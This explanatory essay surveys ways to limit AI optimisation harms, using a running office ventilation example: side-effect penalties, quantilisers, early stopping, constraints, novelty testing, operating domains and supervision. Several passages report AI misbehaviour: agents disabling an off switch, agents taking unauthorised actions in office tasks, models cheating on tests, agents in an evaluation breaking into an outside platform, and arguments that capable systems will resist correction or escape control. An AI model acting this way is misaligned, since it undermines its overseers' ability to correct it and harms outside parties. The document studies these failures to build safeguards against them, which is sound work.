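Stepwise inaction avoided interference and offsetting, but it needs a correction for delayed effects. A vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still whole, so comparing present states shows no harm. The method therefore simulates two futures in which the agent stays idle, one starting after its action and the other starting as if it had done nothing. The vase breaks only in the first.

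The stepwise baseline also fails where doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. In the office, doing nothing leaves a closed damper closed, so the controller is penalised only once, when it closes the damper, but saves heat every hour afterwards. The designers would have to set $\beta$ high enough for that one penalty to outweigh a whole winter's savings.

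Another test gave the agent an off switch that it could disable. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only lost options, but not when it counted every change. Counting every change also discourages useful improvements.

The experiments show which incentives a penalty creates, but they are little help in setting one up in practice. Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each world using a hidden score of what the designers really wanted, but designers who had such a score could optimise it directly. Their exact method also compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds.

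### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents often cause side effects while doing office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 12.8% even among runs that achieved the user's goal, so measuring only success would have missed these violations. Of the kinds of trap in the tasks, ambiguous requests had by far the highest violation rate, at 38.8%, compared with an average of 8.4% for the others. Asking the user what they meant would probably prevent more of these violations than any penalty, but agents may not learn to ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained variants learned to ask on new tasks with ambiguous contacts.

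Overman and Bayati adapted attainable utility preservation to these agents. They replaced the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe default action. The system adjusts the weight of the penalty after every step:

$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$,

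where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed at that step, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the designers will accept and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, one violation raises the weight by 0.095 and each clean step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen clean steps cancel one violation, so the long-run rate settles at no more than one step in twenty.

They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the possible actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. These are the averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps.

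| Method | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths without noticeably reducing reward. The stricter targets reduced reward more. The guarantee requires somebody to observe the harm. In this experiment, separate Sonnet calls identified the violations, so any that Sonnet missed would not be counted. The method also needs a harmless default action. Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, which makes sense because the weight rises only after harm occurs.

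Other recent penalties target a specific harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did favours for one another that could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for that damage reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours that agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic checks that reported which errors an agent's earlier edits had caused seemed to help agents keep cooperating in safer ways.

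*RLVP* (2026) instead penalises steps that break general rules, such as changing something before reading it or repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained only on results learned the tasks but broke the rules. Adding the penalty brought violations close to zero and kept the success rate high. Rules like these cover many unlisted harms caused by careless steps.

### Quantilisers

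Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser in 2016. It starts from a distribution $b(a)$ of actions that people or an existing system would normally take and ranks them by the objective. It then samples from the top fraction $q$ in proportion to $b(a)$, instead of taking the single best action.

This gives a guarantee about harm that nobody has described. Cutting the distribution down to a fraction $q$ makes each remaining action $1/q$ times as likely, so the probability of any action is at most $b(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

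$\sum_a p(a)\,c(a) \le \dfrac{1}{q}\sum_a b(a)\,c(a)$.

A quantiliser's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour has an expected cost of 0.001 and $q$ is 0.01, this limit is 0.1. When the cost is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, an accident that normally happens once in 1,000 decisions could happen as often as once in ten. The last column below assumes that scores are normally distributed.

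| Fraction $q$ | Highest possible expected cost | Average score, in standard deviations above ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 3.4 |

Moving from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 0.9 standard deviations to the score and multiplies the possible harm by ten. The harm reaches this limit when every harmful action scores well. This would happen with the buggy scorer described earlier, which gave a huge bonus to one option in 1,000. The top 1% would contain every option with the bug, so a quantiliser would pick one of them 10% of the time.

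Best-of-$n$ has a similar guarantee. It can select an option only if that option is among the $n$ samples, so its expected harm is at most $n$ times that of a single sample. With 100 samples, the option that the buggy scorer ranks highest has the bug 9.5% of the time, just below the limit of 10%.

In the office, ordinary behaviour could be the settings that caretakers chose by hand in past winters. If none of them ever closed the damper on a working day, a quantiliser never will, even though its model leaves out carbon dioxide. The guarantee stops applying when conditions change. After the landlord replaces the leaky windows, the office gets much less air overall at the caretakers' old damper settings, so ordinary behaviour does more harm than the records suggest.

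The harm an action causes must also not depend on how many other agents take it. Ten identical quantilisers that all favour switching on the heating at 5 a.m. could still overload the building's supply.

A quantiliser's guarantee weakens over long plans if it chooses each step separately. With $q = 0.1$ and ten steps, it can make a given sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution, which makes the guarantee for the sequence useless. Designers should sample complete plans instead, which requires a source of ordinary complete plans.

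### Stopping early

Designers can also increase the strength of the search in stages and stop when the true quality of the results begins to fall. This is much easier if quality has only one turning point. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a theorem to this effect. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability density of selecting an answer with proxy score $x$ at search strength $\theta$, such as $n$ in best-of-$n$. The theorem has two conditions:

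- Increasing $\theta$ always favours higher scores over lower ones. Formally, the density is strictly totally positive of order 2.
- The rate at which $\log p_\theta(x)$ changes with $\theta$ is continuous in $x$ and increases with it.

Best-of-$n$ meets both conditions. The theorem then implies that the average true reward has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

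Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward that is never negative, but this is too general. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 30th and 50th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.5th, and is worth nothing otherwise. Best-of-$n$ then has an average true reward of

$(0.5^n - 0.3^n) + (0.995^n - 0.99^n)$.

This is 0.21 for one sample, 0.04 for seven, 0.25 for 138 and below 0.01 for 1,000, so it has two turning points. For best-of-$n$, the conclusion does hold if the average true reward at each proxy score has at most one turning point as the score rises. That is plausible for many proxies, but designers would have to check it.

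Even with one turning point, stopping at the first decline can be a mistake, because quality may fall before it rises. The tuning method that Khalaf and colleagues propose finds the best setting directly, but it needs true-reward scores for a sample of answers. People could rate a few hundred answers from a language model, but for the ventilation controller somebody would have to judge the office's air at each setting, which would probably have revealed the missing variable anyway.

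### Changing the proxy

Instead of stopping for good, designers can replace the proxy when it stops working. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a precise way to do this, based on how much true utility a feature adds per unit of the shared resource. They call this the feature's sensitivity:

$\dfrac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$.

The proxy should always contain the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, while the others stay constant. In the earlier example with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and true utility $x + y$, the sensitivities at (4, 2) are 0.09 for $x$ and 0.36 for $y$. Moving resources from $x$ to $y$ therefore helps until both reach 3.32, which is the best state. Neth objects that this method requires designers to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and that designers who could do so would hardly need a proxy.

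Neth's alternative, "chill optimization", requires only an overall sense of whether things are getting better or worse. The designers optimise their best available proxy, stop when things get worse, build a better proxy and start again. In the same example, a system that starts at (2, 2) and optimises $x$ would stop at (4, 2), before true utility falls, but would need a better proxy to reach the best state.

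Neth considers this plausible for public policy and AI, but lists several difficulties. True utility may start falling immediately, or the harm may come much later. Something else may have caused the decline, and an institution may have legal reasons to keep going. An AI system might also resist being switched off. In the office, drowsy staff might blame the dark afternoons instead of the air, and mould would appear only after several winters. The method works best for harm that people notice quickly and can undo.

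### A theorem about fixed objectives

The theorem by Marklund and colleagues on capable systems with fixed objectives concerns how much designers would have to tell such a system to make it safe. It makes four main assumptions:

- The objective scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.
- The designers fix the proxy before the system learns about its environment, and never update it.
- The system knows its true environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
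- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent, follow the same distribution and are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable.

Let $V^\dagger$ be the lowest acceptable average true reward. Let $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the system optimises a goal that contains no information about people's preferences. To reach $V^\dagger$, the proxy must carry at least

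$\dfrac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\dfrac{V^\dagger}{v} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\dfrac{1-V^\dagger}{1-v}\right]$, with $v = \bar V + \bar\sigma/2$,

bits of information about the true reward. Here $p$ is the probability that a capable system could bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome.

The factor $1/p$ arises because the designers don't know which outcomes will be attainable. If only one in a million is, they have to describe about a million good outcomes to be reasonably sure that the system can achieve one. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 0.01, the expression in brackets is 2.3 bits, and with $p$ at one in a million the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The 100,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues used could supply at most 100,000 bits, because each is a choice between two answers. Still, 2.3 million bits is only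 about 290 kilobytes. Nobody has measured $p$ or $v$ for a real system, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger, since describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes.

The fourth assumption, which allows no generalisation from one outcome to another, is the least realistic. Marklund and colleagues partly relax it by putting similar outcomes into groups that share a reward, and argue that the requirement can stay just as large. But the groups still have independent rewards from the same distribution, so the designers can't know in advance that a world much like today's is more likely to be acceptable than a random one. Side-effect penalties and quantilisers depend on that knowledge.

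In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that the present world contains information about what people want, partly because people have spent a long time improving it. They measure harm against two values: the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the system, and the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. If a robot knocks over a vase, the outcome is worth slightly less than the first value, while a catastrophe brings it much of the way down to the second. This scale helps anyone choosing an inaction baseline to distinguish a small loss from a disaster.

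Their result about limiting capability, which they call "Goldilocks' law", is weaker than it may sound. The limited system maximises expected proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from policies chosen without knowledge of the environment. The theorem shows that, for any budget of information, optimising some proxy at some strength does better on average than those uninformed policies. It requires only that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others. It doesn't show that the designers' own proxy would work, how large the gain would be or how to find the right strength.

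### Does a limit follow for systems as built?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call for a "principled limit" on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. They argue that training never fully achieves its objective and that no objective fully captures what developers want. Under strong optimisation, the resulting gap can make further progress on the objective useless or harmful. They consider harm a plausible default. Because nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will reach that point, they want developers to stop training early, with a safety margin, or limit the model's size. They expect that, without a limit, capable agents will resist correction and eventually escape human control.

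The mathematical argument depends on whether extreme errors in the objective are more common than extreme successes on the true goal. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only specific families of distributions and that nobody can measure the relevant extremes for a real system. This uncertainty justifies caution, but it doesn't establish that harm is the default. Developers also can't calculate a safety margin below a point they can't locate. Part of the argument weakens the conclusion, because a training procedure that falls short of its objective may also fail to reach the worst extremes.

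Neither Maier and colleagues nor Marklund and colleagues prove that current systems are past a safe limit. Developers usually stop training early, keep the model close to an earlier version and then freeze it. Marklund and colleagues say that such a system doesn't explicitly optimise its objective while in use, but they leave open whether it behaves as though it does. The tests in which newer language models cheated less than older ones show no sign of a general breaking point, though they don't rule one out.

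Limiting optimisation makes most sense where harm is irreversible. A company that over-optimises a chatbot's style can notice the decline and restore last month's version. An operator that lets an agent control an energy grid may not get a second attempt, so it should stop optimising well before evidence of harm appears, even if that means losing some benefit.

### Constraints and penalties

A penalty lowers a system's score when it causes harm, while a hard constraint rules out harmful actions altogether. Krakovna and colleagues generally prefer penalties for limiting side effects, because a rule against irreversible change would stop a robot from breaking eggs for an omelette even if people wanted one. They accept that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the system must avoid.

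*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that an optimiser turns every boundary into a weight that can be traded against other weights. If accuracy contributes 100 points to the reward, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma applies this to language models trained on human ratings and concludes that they can't treat anything as strictly forbidden.

The arithmetic is right for a fixed penalty and an unlimited reward. But if satisfaction can contribute at most 90 points, it cannot outweigh the 100 points for accuracy. Overman and Bayati prove a general version. If no action can gain more than $B$ over the safe default, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least $\kappa$ before weighting, then a weight of $B/\kappa$ rules out all harmful actions. The designers have to know both $B$ and $\kappa$, and $\kappa$ may be zero for a harm that no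 overseer detects.

A true constraint doesn't depend on the size of the reward. The 1,000 ppm limit on carbon dioxide keeps the office's fresh air at 167 L/s, and a penalty of 6.7 watts per ppm gives the same flow. If saving energy then becomes ten times as important, the controller with the penalty cuts the flow to 53 L/s and carbon dioxide settles at about 2,300 ppm, while the controller with the limit stays at 167 L/s. Constrained optimisation also calculates that raising the limit by 1 ppm would save 6.7 watts. Only the designers can use this figure, to judge where to set the limit, and the controller can't exceed the limit to get the saving.

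Sarma replies that a filter outside the optimiser is external management, which shows that the system can't govern itself. That may matter when deciding whether a machine can bear responsibility, but it matters much less to someone who needs the damper to stay open. Sarma also objects, more practically, that a finite list of rules can't anticipate every situation. This is true, and a constraint can also fail when it relies on wrong figures, such as an outdated occupancy profile.

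Training a language model to refuse something doesn't create a hard constraint, because refusal remains one learned tendency among others. Software around the model can impose a hard constraint. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes guards that give each tool call only the permissions it needs, or block calls whose effects are hard to reverse. Blocking irreversible calls protects some things that nobody listed as needing protection, but the guard must be able to identify those calls.

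### What each defence needs to know

| Defence | What designers must know or have | How it could fail in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Side-effect penalty | A model that contains the affected variable, a safe baseline and a suitable weight | The model has no carbon dioxide |
| Penalty adjusted after each step | Prompt reports of harm and a harmless default action | Nobody reports stale air |
| Quantiliser | Examples of ordinary behaviour and how often it does harm under present conditions | New windows make the old damper settings harmful |
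| Early stopping | Whether true quality is rising or falling, in time to act | Mould takes several winters to appear |
| Changing the proxy by sensitivity | Every feature and its effect on true utility | Nobody measures the air |
| Hard constraint | The variable, its limit and a reliable way to measure or calculate it | Thirty people arrive instead of twenty |

Only the quantiliser could have kept the damper open from the first day without a carbon dioxide sensor, a complaint or anyone thinking of the gas. But it would have needed years of caretakers' settings to learn from, and a new kind of system has no such records. Designers of such a system could start with a narrow range of settings that people have already tried, and widen it only as they learn what the new settings do.

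## Testing and supervising the system outside its model

The simplest way to learn what a new setting does is to run the system and watch. A trial finds common problems quickly but can easily miss rare ones, and a variable nobody thought to model is often one that seldom matters.

### How long a trial has to run

Suppose a harmful event has the same probability $p$ each day, independently of other days. The chance of $n$ days without one is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A trial of $n$ days with no harmful events therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that their daily probability is below about $3/n$. If the office controller runs for a year of 250 working days without a harmful event, the true rate could still be as high as one every 83 working days.

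| How often the event happens | Chance that a one-year trial includes it | Failure-free trial needed to rule out that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every 50 working days | 99% | 150 working days |
| Once a year | 63% | 3 years |
| Once in 10 years | 10% | 30 years |
| Once in 100 years | 1% | 300 years |

An event rarer than about once in 17 months has less than an even chance of occurring in a one-year trial. Running the controller in 100 offices for three years would supply the 300 years in the last row, but only if the offices fail independently. A cold spell or a faulty software update would affect all of them at once, so the trial would in effect have sampled only three winters. The bound also assumes that conditions stay the same, so a year without failures in an office with leaky windows is no evidence about the year after the landlord replaces them.

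### Changing the rules in the middle of a test

Testers can cause a rare event instead of waiting for one. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded work on such tests from 2019 to 2023 in a programme called SAIL-ON. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, point out that the people who build an AI agent often write its tests too, so they know in advance what the agent will face. SAIL-ON therefore kept its ten design teams apart from its six evaluation teams and required each agent to work in several domains, including Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds.

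A trial starts with ordinary instances of the task, such as games of Monopoly. The evaluators then introduce a change at a point the agent can't predict, and keep it for the rest of the trial. A baseline agent that has no way to handle novelty goes through the same trial. The evaluators sorted changes into eight types, according to whether they affect objects, other agents, actions, relations, interactions, the environment, goals or events. In chess, for example, the board could gain extra columns, or captured pieces could return to the game after a delay.

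Detection and recovery have separate scores. A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent reports a change after it has happened and not before. The evaluators also count how many instances the agent needs to notice the change and how many trials contain a false alarm. The main recovery score is

$\text{NRP} = \dfrac{\text{agent's performance after the change}}{\text{baseline's performance before the change}}$.

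An agent can score above 1 on this ratio even when its performance has dropped. If it won 76% of its games before the change and 60% afterwards, and the baseline won 50% before the change, the agent scores 1.2 although its win rate fell by 16 percentage points. Designers should therefore also compare the system with its own earlier performance.

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report an independent evaluation of their Monopoly agent. Each trial consisted of 100 games against three simpler players. These are some of the results:

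| Change | Trials correctly detected | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% |
| New kinds of property or action, easy | 40% | 71.1% |
| New kinds of property or action, hard | 48% | 28.9% |
| Different rents or rates, hard | 75% | 61.5% |
| Rearranged board or colour sets, hard | 32% | 81.6% |

The agent failed to detect most rearrangements of the board but kept winning, probably because it read properties' positions from the current game state rather than from memory. It detected difficult new kinds of property or action more often but played badly afterwards. Holder and colleagues likewise conclude from the whole programme that recovery doesn't depend directly on accurate detection, and that describing the change correctly did little to help agents adapt.

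Evaluators can also give credit for stopping safely. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a scenario in which an agent scores 1 for winning, 0 for failing and 0.5 for recognising that something is wrong and aborting the mission. Without the middle score, an agent that carried on and failed would score the same as one that stopped. In *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics puzzles, each changed task needs a different solution from the ordinary one. This rule is useful because a task that the old solution still solves is a weak test of adaptation.

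For the office, the designers could develop the controller using changes under six of the seven inventory headings and leave the seventh to a separate team for testing. An unfamiliar kind of change is a harder test than new examples of a familiar kind. The team might double the number of staff or swap two temperature sensors on a random day in a simulated winter. They would record how long the controller takes to raise an alarm, and the temperature and air quality on the first day and in the last week. Some runs should contain no change, so that the team can count false alarms.

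### Language models and hidden rules

Language models have recently become very good at working out unfamiliar rules. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in early July 2026 and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with software that kept only the notes it chose to save, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. Testers should therefore use the same set-up that the system will have in service.

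ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines a different problem, in which a rule changes after the agent has learned it. Agents repeatedly choose one of four actions, for example in a medical or financial setting, and a hidden rule determines which is best. They can run as many experiments as they like. Partway through, without notice, one factor in the rule is replaced by another and the effect of a second factor reverses.

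On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of eight models with 67.3, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9. Leaving out the change raised the average score by 6.2 points, and letting agents keep the evidence from completed cases raised it by 9.4, so finding the right evidence was at least as hard as coping with the change. Running more experiments didn't guarantee a better score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran 113 per episode, compared with Gemini's 88, but scored 52.9.

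*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that break a specific assumption. Its software examines successful runs of a computing task, finds a condition that those runs relied on and removes it, for example by making a folder read-only. It keeps the changed task only if the old solution fails and another one works.

On the largest of three test sets, average success across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. A model's ordinary success rate poorly predicted how far it fell. GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 94.5% to 61.9%, while Kimi 2.6 dropped only from 92.7% to 74.7%. Telling the models about the change in advance recovered 72% of the loss on average.

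Most failures came after the model had recognised a change. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both did so in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok in only 47.1%. Weaker models more often retried what had just failed. Designers who add an alarm therefore also need to decide in advance what should follow it.

Singh and colleagues found that practice with altered tasks helps. A small model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded on 29.5% of new altered tasks when its training had included such tasks, compared with 11.1% when it hadn't. But the same software produced the changes for both training and testing, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of change it had never practised. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

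### Stating the operating domain and noticing departures

An operating domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. A useful definition gives a limit for each condition, who or what checks it, and what happens when the condition isn't met. For the office, the domain might be up to 20 people, outdoor temperatures of 1 °C or above, and the current windows and room uses. A counter at the door can check the number of people, and a thermometer can check the temperature. Only a person is likely to notice a change in room use, such as a tenant starting to glue furniture, so the landlord needs a reason to report it to whoever runs the controller.

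Software can also look for departures that nobody listed by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. Suppose it checks the predicted room temperature every ten minutes and raises an alarm when the error exceeds three standard deviations. If errors are independent and normally distributed, there would be a false alarm about every two and a half days, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. Requiring three consecutive errors beyond two standard deviations in the same direction would reduce false alarms to about one in 300 days, but the alarm would come at least 20 minutes after the first bad reading. Real temperature errors tend to persist, so designers should set the threshold from recorded errors rather than these figures.

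This method can't detect problems in anything the model doesn't predict. The game-playing agent of Courtis and colleagues stops its plan when a prediction fails, but it checks only the features its program extracts from the screen. The office's temperature could match every prediction while the air went stale. Somebody therefore has to measure a few things the controller doesn't use, for instance by walking round with a carbon dioxide meter on random days.

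When an alarm sounds, the system needs a safe action that does not depend on the faulty model. The office controller could hand the heater to an ordinary thermostat, fix the damper at 200 L/s and notify the caretaker. The heater's 15 kW is just enough for this fallback when it is 20 degrees colder outdoors than indoors. At 25 degrees colder, the fallback needs 18.5 kW, and the rooms get cold. The designers have to test the fallback in the conditions most likely to trigger it, and they rarely test the main system in those conditions.

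### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 accident report, the software's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

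Instead, the software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching several times. With each switch it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The software relied on a closed-world assumption, with fatal results. People cross city streets where they like, but the software had no category for them, and it did not treat the repeated reclassification of one object as a reason to slow down.

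The fallback then failed as well. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had predicted a collision, but Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres because false alarms were a problem. After the delay, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake at full force when it could no longer avoid a collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking hard, at 7 m/s², as soon as the software predicted the collision would have reduced that to under 25 mph, even if the brakes had needed a fifth of a second to take hold.

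Uber relied on the operator behind the wheel to deal with such situations, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. A few months before the crash, it had also gone from two operators per car to one. The operator was looking at a phone. The Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. People are bad at watching a system that almost always works, so a supervisor who must react within seconds cannot reliably make up for a category the software lacks.

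### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, Waymo's driverless taxis had a rule for this situation, which was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In uncertain cases, the car also sent a request to a remote worker and waited for confirmation that it could cross.

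Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says these confirmation checks date from the company's early deployment and were effective in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. But so many lights failed at once that requests for confirmation arrived faster than remote workers could answer them, and some cars stood waiting at junctions.

A queue like this can form suddenly. Waymo hasn't published its staffing, but suppose remote workers can answer 2,400 requests an hour. If 2,300 requests arrive each hour, the queue stays manageable, but if 3,000 arrive, it grows by 600 an hour. A car that sends a request after one hour then waits 15 minutes, and one that sends it after two hours waits 30. In a test with one car or one dark junction, every request would get a prompt answer.

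In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of these stops, the car later continued by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It says the surge began at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended service at about 5:55.

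*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because ending the service did not clear the cars already on the road. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for over two and a half hours in total, and spent most of that time on hold. SFMTA says that its records were not made for measuring the effect of driverless cars and that this effect is difficult to separate from that of the power cut.

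Each part of the fallback was sensible for one car, since stopping or asking a person when unsure is usually safer than guessing. It failed because one cause put hundreds of cars into the same state and the hotline came under pressure at the same time. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing them might have required moving them in a particular order. A system that handles each car separately can't easily do that.

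Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that its cars need fewer confirmations. These changes deal with power cuts, but SFMTA wants more general preparation, with emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the same hotline on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls, lasting 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

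Anyone designing a fallback can estimate in advance how many copies of the system could need help in the same hour and how many people would be available to help.

### An agent incident in 2026

For a language-model agent, the operating domain is mainly the computers, accounts and data it is allowed to use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that a test environment may not be isolated even if everyone assumes it is.

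The evaluation's designers would have listed what the agents were supposed to attack. But the harm was to an outside company, and the evaluation's scores would not have measured it. Supervisors of such agents therefore need to watch whether the agents leave their assigned domain as well as what they do inside it, and need a way to stop many agents at once.

### Keeping a record of surprises

A surprise is useful only if somebody records it and changes something in response. Each record should include what the system predicted, what happened, what the system did and whether any alarm sounded. Records should also cover near misses, because they are far more common than accidents. Somebody then has to decide whether to add a variable to the model, narrow the operating domain or enlarge the fallback, and enter the surprise in the inventory with a date. The unanswered calls of June 2025 would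 have been one such entry.

The record also gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing rule, which came out of wartime codebreaking and which ecologists later applied to species, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If the office has logged 40 surprises and six kinds have occurred only once, the chance is about 15%, though this counts only surprises that somebody noticed. If the figure stays high from one winter to the next, the model is still missing a lot, and the designers shouldn't widen the controller's range of settings.

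### Whether a supervisor can catch everything

Some writers on AI safety argue that no supervisor, human or machine, could detect and correct all the effects of a very capable system. To predict every effect, the supervisor would need a model of the whole world, including itself, because any simpler model leaves something out. The system's uncorrected effects then change its surroundings, creating conditions in which nobody has tested it, and its behaviour there has further unforeseen effects. Over time, the effects that escape correction persist and spread. In the strongest version of the argument, such a system would eventually escape control, so nobody should build it.

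adamShimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, supports part of this argument. Engineers normally assume that they can study a problem in isolation, that the forces involved have known limits and that they can safely try again after a failure. Strong optimisation undermines all three, according to adamShimi, because it exploits channels outside the model and might cause a catastrophe on the first attempt. The evolved circuit that picked up radio signals is a small example of the first problem.

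A supervisor can correct an effect it didn't predict if somebody measures the effect and can reverse it. A thermostat, for example, compensates for an open fire door even if its model doesn't include the door. It does nothing about stale air because it doesn't measure air quality.

Another reply is that missed effects need not build up. Suppose each uncorrected effect leads on average to $r$ further ones. If $r$ is below 1, one original effect leads on average to a total of $1/(1-r)$ effects, counting itself, which is 2 when $r$ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If $r$ is 1 or more, the expected total grows without limit. A supervisor who catches a share $c$ of effects before they spread reduces $r$ to $r(1-c)$. If $r$ is 1.5, catching more than a third of effects keeps the expected total finite, so supervision can be useful even when it misses many of them.

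Defenders of the argument can answer that a more capable system would raise $r$ and make its effects harder to detect, so a supervisor might need to catch a larger share of them but actually catch a smaller one. This may be true, but nobody has measured $r$ for any real system. The calculation also treats all effects as equally serious, but a single missed effect could be catastrophic even if it led to no others.

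Another objection is that the argument would also apply to people, who can't foresee all the effects of their inventions either. Its defenders reply that people have a lasting reason to correct their mistakes, because they depend on the same air, water and food as everyone else, and that a machine would have no such reason. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the corrections must fail.

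The claim that nobody can catch every effect seems right, and it already holds for the office controller. The further claim that control must eventually fail requires missed effects to be serious and either spread or arrive too fast to correct, and the argument mostly assumes this. Where those conditions might hold, adamShimi advises finding a solution that works without any limit on the system's capability, or else finding or enforcing a limit. In practice, that means restricting what the system can reach before relying on supervision. If supervision of the office controller fails, people will be cold or drowsy until somebody complains. An operator shouldn't give an agent access to a power grid if the agent could use it to cause irreversible harm before anyone could stop it.
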